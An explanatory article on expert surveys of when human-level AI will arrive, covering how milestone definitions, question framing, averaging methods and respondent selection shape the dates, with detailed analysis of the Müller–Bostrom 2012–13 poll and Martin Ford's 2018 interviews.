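# Expert surveys on when human-level AI will arrive, and how question wording and respondents' age affect the answers

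## What the surveys ask and how an answer becomes a date

Expert surveys on AI timelines ask people who work in or near artificial intelligence when machines will match human abilities. The British AI researcher Donald Michie ran the earliest known survey in 1972, with 67 British and American computer scientists. By January 2024, *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a running list from the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, had 20 entries.

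The answers differ widely. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on a poll of the hundred most-cited AI authors. The typical respondent saw an even chance that human-level machines would exist by 2050. The people the writer Martin Ford interviewed in 2018 gave an average date near 2100.

Some of that gap may be disagreement about the technology, but the way organisers run a survey also affects the date. They may word the question differently, for instance by asking for a year instead of a probability, or define the milestone differently, so that respondents put dates on different events. They may also use a different kind of average to combine the answers, or ask different people. Two headline dates often reflect several of these differences at once.

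### Choosing a milestone

The best-known name for human-level AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that matches people across a very wide range of mental tasks, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while Microsoft has described AGI as matching human performance at all tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes both and notes that the human in either definition could be the best at a task, a random person, or an average over all humanity. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the mental abilities of a well-educated individual as its standard and excludes motor skills and economic effects. A survey that asks experts when "AGI" will arrive without defining it therefore collects dates for several different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes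 much of the apparent disagreement about timelines to these differences in definition.

Müller and Bostrom avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" for another reason. When they wrote their questionnaire in 2012, the term was associated with a small group of researchers who wanted to build general AI directly, and they did not want respondents to link the survey to any camp. They instead coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as "a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have done better to specify whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people have. The two can differ because a great many people work in a few jobs, such as driver and shop assistant, while few work in each of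 hundreds of specialised ones.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by AI Impacts, gave HLMI a second definition that is much harder to meet. The survey polled authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition covers every task rather than most professions, and it also requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. The paper notes that, other things equal, surveys using the easier definition should produce earlier dates.

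Some ESPAI respondents are asked instead about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is very close to that of HLMI. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks, or is itself one large task, so machines that beat people at every task would seem to make every occupation automatable, or nearly so. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument, but allows that respondents may see the two as less closely connected. It is therefore open to dispute whether HLMI and FAOL differ in definition or only in wording.

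A definition of human-level AI has to fix several details, and changing any of them changes the event being dated. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) shows this by trying to make Müller and Bostrom's one-line definition more precise. Muehlhauser's version requires a machine that can do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, at least as well as the median person paid to do them, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human cost. He adds that someone interested in the job market might prefer 70% of occupations, a year of training and no more than the human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and require the skill of the 90th-percentile worker at any cost.

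*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that definitions based on market effect mix a claim about capability with the economics of deployment. Under the ESPAI definition, a machine that could do everything but cost more than human workers would not be HLMI, but it could later become HLMI through a fall in price alone.

Whether a definition includes physical work matters at least as much. The Forecasting Research Institute, which questions the same experts repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), leaves it out. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly defines AGI as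 AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level. A system that could do the work of lawyers, programmers and accountants but not plumbers might meet both definitions, but it would not meet the ESPAI definition, which includes physical work.

ESPAI instructs respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore tasks where being human is itself the point, such as sitting on a jury. A country could therefore reach HLMI in this sense with all its workers still in their jobs. LEAP's definition is a little stricter because the system must be commercially available, but it doesn't require any customer to have replaced workers with it.

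The table also includes the milestone from Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which sits between the two meanings of HLMI.

| Milestone | How much work | Compared with | Physical work | Cost limit | Possible or on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | A typical human | Not excluded | None | Possible |
| Human-level machine intelligence, Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid for the task | Not excluded | None | Possible |
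| HLMI, ESPAI | Every task | Human workers | Not excluded | Cheaper than people | Possible |
| FAOL, ESPAI | Every occupation | Human workers | Not excluded | Cheaper than people | Possible |
| AGI, LEAP | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | The 90th-percentile professional | Excluded | Five times human cost | On sale |

### A forecast as a curve

Few experts have a single year in mind. A curve describes their beliefs more fully by showing, for each future year, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. This curve, called a cumulative distribution function, cannot fall, because anything that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. Grace and colleagues therefore threw out replies to the 2022 and 2023 surveys that gave a later year a lower probability.

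A hypothetical respondent to a 2020 survey might give the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. Most summaries report the 50% year, which here is 2050.

An organiser can ask the respondent about her curve in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the organiser names probabilities and she gives a year for each, answering 2030 for 10%, 2050 for 50% and 2090 for 90%. In the fixed-years framing, the organiser names years and she gives the probabilities, so the same three years would get the answers 10%, 50% and 90%. In practice, organisers pick round distances, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, which for her means 2030, 2040 and 2060. Her answer for 2030 is still 10%, while her answer for 2040 must lie between 10% and 50%, and her answer for 2060 between 50% and 90%. If her curve rises smoothly, about 30% and 65% would fit.

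The two framings cover different points on the curve but are otherwise "logically equivalent", according to the 2016 survey's organisers. The 2022 and 2023 surveys randomly gave each respondent only one framing, so one person's answers under both framings can't be compared, but the two groups are alike on average. If respondents are consistent, the two groups should produce roughly the same combined curve, and any large gap between them measures the effect of the wording.

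Three points are not yet a curve. The ESPAI analysts fill in the rest with a gamma curve, a standard formula with two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. A computer picks the pair that brings the curve closest to the three answers. For the invented respondent this works well. With *t* as the number of years after 2020, the gamma curve

F(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/18) · e^(−*t*/18)

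gives 11% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. Other people's answers fit less neatly, since two adjustable numbers cannot in general match three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found individual curves that missed one of the three answers badly, although the combined forecast barely changed when he used a more flexible formula. A gamma curve also climbs to 100% in the end, as Zhang and colleagues caution, even if the respondent thinks that the machine may never come.

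Some organisers have asked for a date without a probability. AI Impacts lists three such surveys from 2005 to 2007 and considers it unclear how participants interpreted the question. They may have meant their 50% year or the single most likely year. On the curve above, the most likely year is about 2038, twelve years before the invented respondent's 50% year.

Even a clearly stated 50% year doesn't show how widely a respondent's probabilities are spread over time. A second respondent could also give a 50% chance by 2050, but 10% by 2045 and 90% by 2055. She would think arrival before the mid-2040s very unlikely, whereas the first respondent sees a 10% chance by 2030. Adamczewski therefore recommends that summaries give at least two points on the curve.

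### From many answers to one date

Suppose five people give these 50% years: 2030, 2040, 2050, 2100 and 2500. The median, or middle answer, is 2050. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 2144, which is later than four of the five answers. If the fifth respondent had said 2110 instead of 2500, the mean would have been 2066 and the median would still have been 2050.

With real respondents, too, the mean year tends to be later than the median, sometimes much later, because respondents can name a year far in the future but can't sensibly name one in the past. The form that Müller and Bostrom used accepted any year from 2012 to 5000.

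"Never" makes the problem worse, because it is not a number. Müller and Bostrom put a "never" box beside the years and left those replies out of both averages. Grace and colleagues kept them in. For 2022 they replaced "never" with the latest year that any other respondent had given, and for 2023 with 100 million years. If the fifth of the invented respondents says "never" instead of 2500, the three treatments give:

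| What happens to "never" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2045 | 2055 |
| Set to the latest year anyone else gave | 2050 | 2064 |
| Set to 100 million years | 2050 | About the year 20 million |

Leaving out "never" answers makes the group look more confident of an early date than it is, because it excludes the most doubtful respondents. The median can include "never", because it depends only on the order of the answers, and "never" comes after every date. If more than half the group answers "never", the median is "never" too. There is no good way to include "never" in a mean of years.

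The ESPAI analysts avoid that problem by averaging probabilities instead of years. For each calendar year, they take the mean of the probabilities on all the respondents' curves. These means form the aggregate curve, and the headline date is the year in which it crosses 50%. A respondent who gives 0% for every year still delays that date, but not by millions of years. If one of five respondents is such a sceptic, the other four must average 62.5% before the aggregate curve reaches 50%.

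Other ways of combining people's curves are defensible. Adamczewski prefers the median curve, though with very low confidence that it is an improvement. The median curve is convenient because taking the median of the probabilities gives the same result as taking the median of the years. Two numbers define each person's gamma curve, and Zhang and colleagues take the median of each number across respondents, partly because outliers affect medians less.

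### Who answers

The surveys have used "expert" for different groups. Müller and Bostrom wrote to participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants at two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited authors. AI Impacts selects people only by whether they have recently published at certain conferences, so many of the researchers it invites have never worked on general AI. By contrast, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a carefully chosen panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere.

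Nobody has found a group that is clearly the right one to ask. People trying to build AGI work on the most relevant problems, but AI Impacts argues that they are likely to be optimistic, because optimists are more inclined to enter the field and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. Other AI researchers have less of this bias but also less of the relevant knowledge. Being good at building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that there are only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

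The results also depend on who replies. Müller and Bostrom heard from 65% of the AGI conference participants but only 10% of the Greek association. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had a response rate of 15%. A low rate does not distort the results if those who reply think like those who do not, but the possible error is large. If 15 of 100 researchers reply and all of them name dates before 2060, the median for all 100 could still be after 2100. People who find the question silly have a reason not to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he would not think of responding to "such a biased questionnaire".

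For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues described the topic only vaguely in their invitations, paid participants $50, and compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents on measures such as citations, region and the year they started a PhD. Such comparisons can show that the two groups have similar careers, but not what dates the non-respondents would have given. To get such dates for their own survey, Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails urging 28 non-respondents to take part, and got three more replies.

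## The Müller and Bostrom survey of 2012–13

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people. They wanted a broader sample than earlier polls, which had reached small or specialised groups, and questions similar enough to the earlier ones to show whether opinion was changing. They chose four polls for comparison, from 1972, 2006, 2009 and 2011, but only the 2011 poll had asked a question much like theirs.

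### The earlier polls

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the results of the 1972 poll as a graph with a few lines of comment. The graph shows how many years the 67 computer scientists polled expected to pass before a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie wrote that nobody yet had an objective basis for such predictions, so he could only record samples of opinion. He almost certainly ran the poll himself, although he gave so little detail that AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* calls this unclear. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found in the archives that Michie had already tried the same survey at a small meeting of AI researchers at Lake Como in June 1972.

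Müller and Bostrom reprint five values from Michie's graph as percentages, with 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to only 62%. They make more sense as numbers of people, with 62 of the 67 respondents answering this question. In that case, 29% chose 20 years or less, 31% chose 50 years and 40% chose more than 50. Those shares are close to the 27%, 32% and 42% that Muehlhauser, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, takes from a table printed elsewhere in 1973. Reading the values as numbers of people raises the share who expected human-level machines within 50 years from 37% to about 60%.

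The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this was longer than the median in almost every later survey, which was 30 to 40 years, although early AI researchers have a reputation for absurd optimism. The 50-year figure may overstate how long respondents expected to wait, because they apparently had only five options, and people who thought 35 years might have rounded up to 50.

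The next poll took place in 2006 at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that launched the field. The audience, who voted with wireless devices, included all the living participants of the 1956 workshop, other prominent researchers and a group of graduate students. The results stayed unpublished until Müller and Bostrom got them from the organisers. One question asked for the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 50 (41%) chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". The other 23 expected it within 50 years.

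Two other questions from the same day, about when people would understand the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, got much less pessimistic answers. Asked about the brain's basic operations, 44 of 89 voters said within 50 years and 19 said "never". Asked about its architecture, 51 of 110 said within 50 years and 15 said "never". The drop from 50 "never" votes to 15 suggests that the words "every other aspect" led many people to choose that answer. However, not everybody voted each time, and someone could consistently expect a simulation of human thought and doubt that it would cover every aspect of intelligence.

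In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 participants at a conference on AGI when AI would reach three milestones. As a group, the participants gave AI an even chance of passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. In the Turing test, a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at another conference in 2011 and got 35 replies, a response rate of 41%. They asked for the years by which "human-level machine intelligence" would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The median 50% year was 2050. Müller and Bostrom call this group "a bit more guarded" than the 2009 group, though many people belonged to both.

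| Poll | Answers | Milestone | Form of the answer | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | About 62 | Intelligence at adult human level | One of five numbers of years | 50 years (2022) |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | One of four periods, or "never" | More than 50 years (after 2056) |
| Baum and the Goertzels, 2009 | 21 | School exam; Turing test; Nobel-level research | Year for a 50% chance | 2030; 2040; 2045 |
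| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | Years for 10%, 50% and 90% | 2050 |

The typical answer seems to move forward by more than a decade between 2006 and 2009. But the audience, the milestone and the form of the answer also changed, so the table can't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

### The questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom wanted as many replies as possible, so they kept their form to a single web page, with four questions about AI and three about the respondent. It began with their one-line definition of HLMI. They had wanted to avoid the terms "artificial general intelligence", "singularity", "cognitive system" and "artificial intelligence", though the last still appeared in the form's title. They thought "human-level intelligence" was too elusive and likely to provoke resistance. Their definition covers only what the machine can do, and they thought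 a machine that met it would very likely pass the Turing test too.

Some respondents still found the definition ambiguous. Their remarks appear in *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, among the survey results on the website of PT-AI, Müller's conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Rolf Pfeifer was not sure what "most human professions" meant, and added that the professions would have changed completely by the time such a machine existed. An anonymous respondent asked whether a system built for a single profession would count, or only one that could learn a profession from human-style education. The same person noted that "most" would be easier to reach if "scientist" counted as one profession rather than hundreds of specialities.

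Mark Bishop objected that someone might expect machines to match people in several tightly specified professions by a certain year and still deny that they could ever do so across most professions at once. That person would have to answer "never", while another respondent with the same view of the technology but a looser reading of the definition might answer 2040. Some of the spread in the results may therefore come from how respondents read the definition.

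The first question asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and respondents could tick any number of 17 options. Müller and Bostrom put it first to make people think about what HLMI would involve before they named a date. Everyone got it, so the results can't show whether it changed the dates. Müller and Bostrom also wanted to know whether supporters of particular approaches expected HLMI sooner or later than others, and found no relevant correlation.

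Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, and artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, came fourth with 39.6%. Some people may have filled in the form carelessly. About 30 (17.8%) chose the option "no method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only seven said in the next question that HLMI would never reach a 50% chance. At least 23 of the 30 must have named a year for a 50% chance or left the box blank. Perhaps they took the option to mean that no single method would be enough.

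For the second question, respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science would continue "without major negative disruption". They were supposed to ignore risks such as nuclear war or a long economic collapse, so their dates are somewhat earlier than their unconditional forecasts would be.

### Four groups and one pooled median

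The PT-AI group had attended Müller's conference in Thessaloniki in 2011. Most of its members did theoretical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The AGI group had attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on building AGI and one on its impacts. Its members believed the field should return to general AI, and the vast majority did technical work. The EETN group was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers. The TOP100 group consisted of the 100 most-cited living AI authors. They were older and more senior than the average academic, so their answers are relevant to the question of age.

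The first two groups knew the organisers, and Müller and Bostrom think this is why those groups replied more often. A person who belonged to two groups got one invitation, but the organisers counted the reply in both, so the 170 responses may come from slightly fewer people. In the table, the mean is in brackets after each median.

| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
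| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 (2043) | 2048 (2092) | 2080 (2247) |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 (2033) | 2040 (2073) | 2065 (2130) |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 (2033) | 2050 (2097) | 2093 (2292) |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 (2034) | 2050 (2072) | 2070 (2168) |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 (2036) | 2040 (2081) | 2075 (2183) |

The survey's best-known result is the pooled median, an even chance of HLMI by 2040. The AGI group's median was also 2040, but the other three groups' medians were 2048, 2050 and 2050. People from the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 responses (42%), enough to bring the pooled median down to their own. Without them, it would lie between 2048 and 2050, because a pooled median can't fall outside the range of the groups' medians.

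The pooled median was exactly 2040, rather than somewhere between 2040 and 2048 as one might expect, probably because people like round years. If many respondents in every group chose 2040, the middle of the combined list can easily fall among those answers. In their summary, Müller and Bostrom give the even chance as "around 2040-2050", which describes the four groups better than the single year does. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* mistakenly repeats the pooled medians in the row for the most-cited authors, which makes them look ten years more optimistic than they were.

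The AGI group's weight in the sample also affects the pooled answer to a later question. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The pooled median was 75%. The median was 90% in the AGI group and 60%, 55% and 50% in the other three.

Other surveys suggest that people who attend AGI conferences tend to expect earlier dates. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees of three conferences in 2018. Those from a meeting that included the annual AGI conference gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those from two mainstream AI conferences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2065 among 200 authors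 from AI conferences, 2061 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing program. Müller and Bostrom's pooled median of 2040 is closer to the median for Walsh's non-experts than to those for his experts.

However, the differences between the groups depend on which figures are compared. The AGI group's mean 50% year (2073) was no earlier than that of the most-cited authors (2072). The median 10% years ranged only from 2020 to 2024, with the Greek association's the earliest. That group also had the latest median 90% year, 2093, so its typical member was much less sure of the date than the typical AGI attendee.

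Answers also varied far more within each group than between groups. The standard deviation of the 50% years, a measure of how widely answers spread around their mean, was 110 years for the most-cited authors and 200 for the Greek association. A few very late answers can produce standard deviations this large.

### Leaving out "never"

Two respondents ticked "never" at the 10% mark, seven (4.1%) at the 50% mark and 28 (16.5%) at the 90% mark. Leaving out the seven at the 50% mark makes little difference to the averages. If everyone else named a year, there were 163 dates, and adding seven "never" answers at the late end moves the median three or four places along the list.

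At the 90% mark the effect is larger. The published median of 2075 is the middle of at most 142 dates, so about 71 people, or 42% of the 170 respondents, named that year or an earlier one. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median moves to about 60% of the way through the list of named years. The published tables don't show which year that is, but it can't be earlier than 2075. Müller and Bostrom's summary, that experts think HLMI "very likely (with 90% probability) by 2075", therefore matches the answers of a little under half of the respondents.

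A respondent who ticked "never" at the 90% mark may still have thought HLMI possible. Someone who sees an 80% chance that people will ever build HLMI should name a year for 50% and tick "never" for 90%. Of the 28 who ticked "never" at the 90% mark, at least 21 did not tick it at the 50% mark, so most of them probably held a view of this kind. Only the two who ticked "never" at the 10% mark ruled HLMI out almost completely.

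At AI@50, by contrast, 41% had voted "never". The 2006 question asked about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, which is harder than doing most professions, and it didn't let people answer with probabilities. The way people took part may also have mattered, since sceptics could more easily ignore the 2012 email than a vote at Dartmouth, where they were already in the room with voting devices.

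### The people who did not reply

Müller and Bostrom worried about this. Their letter to the most-cited authors asked them to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at the Thessaloniki conference, still refused. He wrote that talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI".

Even some who did reply thought the questionnaire did not suit sceptics. Tom Ziemke wrote that most of it made sense only for people who believe HLMI is possible, since the later questions told everyone to assume it would exist. Bishop suspected that the sample leaned towards optimism, and a comment by another respondent, Sam Freed, supports this suspicion. Freed said he would not be in the field of human-like AI if he "were not strongly optimistic about the foreseeable future".

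The organisers followed up by personal email with 28 randomly chosen non-respondents, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the most-cited authors. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased towards early dates, and the Greek association because they had no record of which members had replied. Three people replied, one from the PT-AI group and two from the most-cited authors.

Müller and Bostrom report only how far these replies lay from each group's averages, so the dates here are calculated from those differences. On average, the two most-cited authors gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2015, 50% by 2025 and 90% by 2030. Their 50% year was 25 years earlier than their group's median. The PT-AI participant was more doubtful, giving a 10% chance by 2031 and a 90% chance only after 2240. The two published differences for this participant's 50% year are inconsistent, with one giving 2083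 and the other 2103, but both dates are later than the group's median of 2048.

The organisers concluded that so small a sample "forbids confident judgment", but that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates. Muehlhauser likewise says that the replies from the two most-cited authors are not much, but are "some evidence". To see how weak this evidence is, suppose that two-thirds of the authors who hadn't replied expected HLMI after 2050, the median answer among those who had. Two of them picked at random would both name earlier dates one time in nine. If they held the same views as the authors who had replied, this would happen about one time in four. The two replies are therefore only about twice as likely if there was no bias as if there was a large one.

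Even that assumes the two replies were a random sample of the silent authors, which they were not. Fifteen of the 17 also ignored the personal emails, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the survey would probably be among them. The follow-up mostly reached people who needed another reminder and may never have objected to the survey.

This problem is most serious for the poll of the world's most-cited AI authors, which would otherwise be the best evidence. Its median of 2050 comes from 29 people, and the organisers had warned in their letter that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". In 2015 Muehlhauser reviewed the surveys that then existed and singled out this poll. In most of the others, he wrote, the participants were mainly people from outside AI science, enthusiasts for human-level AI, or people chosen by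 no objective criterion. He proposed repeating the poll every three to five years with perhaps 300 authors and a much greater effort to get replies.

### Perception or forecast

Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception" of experts, and that readers should take the results with some grains of salt. They knew that past forecasts about AI had often been wrong, and that forecasters tend to give a date about 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The pooled median in their own survey was close to that, at 27 or 28 years ahead.

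Muehlhauser suggests that such clustering may occur because people who have no idea when a technology will arrive name a date 10 to 50 years away. Anything sooner seems unjustified without a clear path to it, and anything later seems overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. When he looked over a chart of past predictions, the typical date seemed to get about a year later with every year that passed. If such guessing explains the 2012–13 answers, the agreement of three groups on roughly 2050 is weak evidence of when HLMI will come. Pfeifer wrote of his own reply that he found it extremely hard to give informed answers that went "beyond mere guessing".

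Müller and Bostrom still concluded that there was reason enough to study the impact of superintelligence in advance, because experts think it is likely to come within a few decades and may well be bad for humanity. They also gave a more modest version of the argument that does not depend on the survey. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent machines would be good for humanity.

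## Martin Ford's interviews of 2018

Five years after Müller and Bostrom wrote to the most-cited AI authors, Martin Ford asked a smaller and more famous group when there would be a 50% chance that human-level AI exists. He interviewed 23 people between February and August 2018 for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (Packt Publishing), which came out that year. Nearly all the interviews lasted at least an hour, but much of that time went to other subjects, such as jobs, weapons and the interviewees' careers. Ford calls his poll a "very informal survey".

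### Who Ford asked, and what he asked them

Ford chose the interviewees himself. He admits that any such list is subjective, but thinks that almost anyone who knows the field would name many of the same people. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them, and Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind. Seven of the 23 worked or had worked for Google or its parent company. A few were not mainly AI researchers, including Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur whose company was developing brain interfaces, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had helped run the 2012–13 survey.

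Ford says in his introduction that he asked for the year in which human-level AI "might be achieved, with a 50 percent probability". In the results chapter, he says he asked for a date when there would be "at least a 50 percent probability". The two wordings are equivalent if people name the first year that qualifies. His wording is looser in the printed conversations. He asked Brooks, a roboticist, the 50% question, but he asked the psychologist Gary Marcus only for "the timeframe" and the computer scientist Stuart Russell for a prediction of when "we might achieve AGI".

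Ford set no fixed definition, and treated AGI and human-level AI as the same thing. This left his questions open to interpretation, as his exchange with Hinton shows. Ford suggested that AGI meant an AI that could reason generally, as a human does. Hinton accepted this, but thought general reasoning would take quite a long time. He expected neural networks to become much better than people at some things while staying much worse at others. Ford then asked about a computer as intelligent as a person overall, and Hinton doubted that anyone would build such a single general-purpose machine. Hinton gave a range, of 10 to 100 years, only after Ford switched to a two-hour Turing test.

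Brooks pointed out that a chess program doesn't know what a game is or that humans exist, and said that a machine equivalent to a human would need "that full awareness". A machine could carry out most human professions, and so count as HLMI under Müller and Bostrom's definition, without meeting his more demanding standard.

Five of the 23 declined to name a year. Only two of the other 18 let Ford print their names beside their guesses: Brooks, who said 2200, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029. Kurzweil had publicly given that date since 1999. Ford told The Verge (2018) that people who gave early dates were probably worried about being held to them.

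Packt Publishing edited the transcripts for clarity, and the interviewees could then revise and expand them. The interviewees' reasons are therefore fairly well considered, even where their dates were quick guesses.

### The 18 guesses

| Year | Years from 2018 | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 11 | 1 |
| 2036 | 18 | 1 |
| 2038 | 20 | 1 |
| 2040 | 22 | 1 |
| 2068 | 50 | 3 |
| 2080 | 62 | 1 |
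| 2088 | 70 | 1 |
| 2098 | 80 | 2 |
| 2118 | 100 | 3 |
| 2168 | 150 | 2 |
| 2188 | 170 | 1 |
| 2200 | 182 | 1 |

The only average Ford gives is the mean, 2099. The median is 2093, halfway between the ninth-earliest guess (2088) and the tenth (2098). The middle half of the guesses runs from 2068 to 2118. Four people expected human-level AI by 2040, and the other 14 expected it in 2068 or later, at least 50 years away.

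Ford asked for a year, but most people seem to have answered with a number of years from 2018. Thirteen of the 18 guesses are a whole multiple of ten years from 2018, whereas chance would produce about two. Of the other five, 2040, 2080 and 2200 are round calendar years, and only 2029 and 2036 are round in neither sense. Someone who says "a hundred years" probably isn't distinguishing 2118 from 2110 or 2130, so the exact median deserves little weight. A single different answer could also have moved it to 2088 or 2098.

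The latest answers affect the mean more than the median. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks conceded that he might have skewed the average a little, and added that he wished he had said 2300. That change would have raised the mean to about 2105 and left the median at 2093. Without his answer, the mean would be about 2093.

The five refusals could matter more. The median for the whole group of 23 would be 2068 if all five privately expected dates before 2068, and 2118 if all five expected dates after 2118. Even the earlier median was 50 years away at the time. Many interviewees told Ford that there were too many unknown obstacles to pick a year, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that someone expected a late date.

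### A fair comparison with the most-cited authors

Ford called his group's average guess of 2099 "quite pessimistic" compared with other surveys, most of which, he wrote, clustered between 2040 and 2050. Only one of the 18 guesses he collected falls in that range. However, he was comparing his group's mean with the other groups' medians, and the mean of such guesses tends to be later than the median.

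Ford also did not mention that the 2016 survey of conference authors is an exception in the AI Impacts list he cites. The list gives median 50% years between 2035 and 2050 for seven other surveys, but medians from 2056 to at least 2106 for the 2016 survey, depending on how the organisers asked the question. Ford's median of 2093 falls within the 2016 survey's range, so his group was pessimistic compared with the older surveys but not with the newest one.

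Müller and Bostrom's 2013 poll of the hundred most-cited authors is the closest match to Ford's interviews among the older surveys. Both asked eminent people for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI. The table gives each answer as a number of years after the survey, because people who think in round numbers of years from now will name a later date if asked later.

| | Most-cited authors, 2013 | Ford's interviewees, 2018 | Difference |
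|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 29 of 100 | 18 of 23 | |
| Median wait | 37 years (2050) | 75 years (2093) | 38 years |
| Mean wait | 59 years (2072) | 81 years (2099) | 22 years |

Ford compared 2099 with 2040–2050, a gap of about 50 to 60 years. Comparing median with median reduces the gap to 38 years, and comparing mean with mean reduces it to 22. The means are closer because a few of the most-cited authors gave very late dates, which pulled their group's mean 22 years past its median. Nobody in Ford's book went beyond 2200, so his mean is only six years later than his median. The medians better represent the typical person in each group, and by that measure Ford's interviewees expected to wait about twice as long.

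Some of the difference could be luck, because both groups are small. Four of Ford's 18 respondents named a year within 37 years of being asked, compared with about 15 of the 29 most-cited authors. Neither group was a random sample, but if both had been drawn at random from people with the same range of views, Ford's would contain so few early answers only about 4% of the time. Luck is therefore a possible explanation but not a very likely one.

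How each group was recruited may have widened the gap between their dates. Ford got an answer from 78% of the people he interviewed, and a sceptic would have found it harder to avoid his question than to ignore an email. If sceptics were missing from the 2013 poll, the gap arose partly because the poll's dates were too early, not because Ford's interviewees were unusually pessimistic. However, Ford doesn't say how many people declined an interview, and a writer may choose different experts than a ranking by citations would.

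Ford's printed question also lacked Müller and Bostrom's instruction to set disasters aside. Hinton told Ford there was a "big probability" that something else, such as nuclear war or an engineered virus, would wipe out humanity within a hundred years. Allowing for such risks pushes back the year by which someone gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving. Ford's failure to define the milestone could have had the same effect, since an interviewee could imagine something much harder than doing most human professions.

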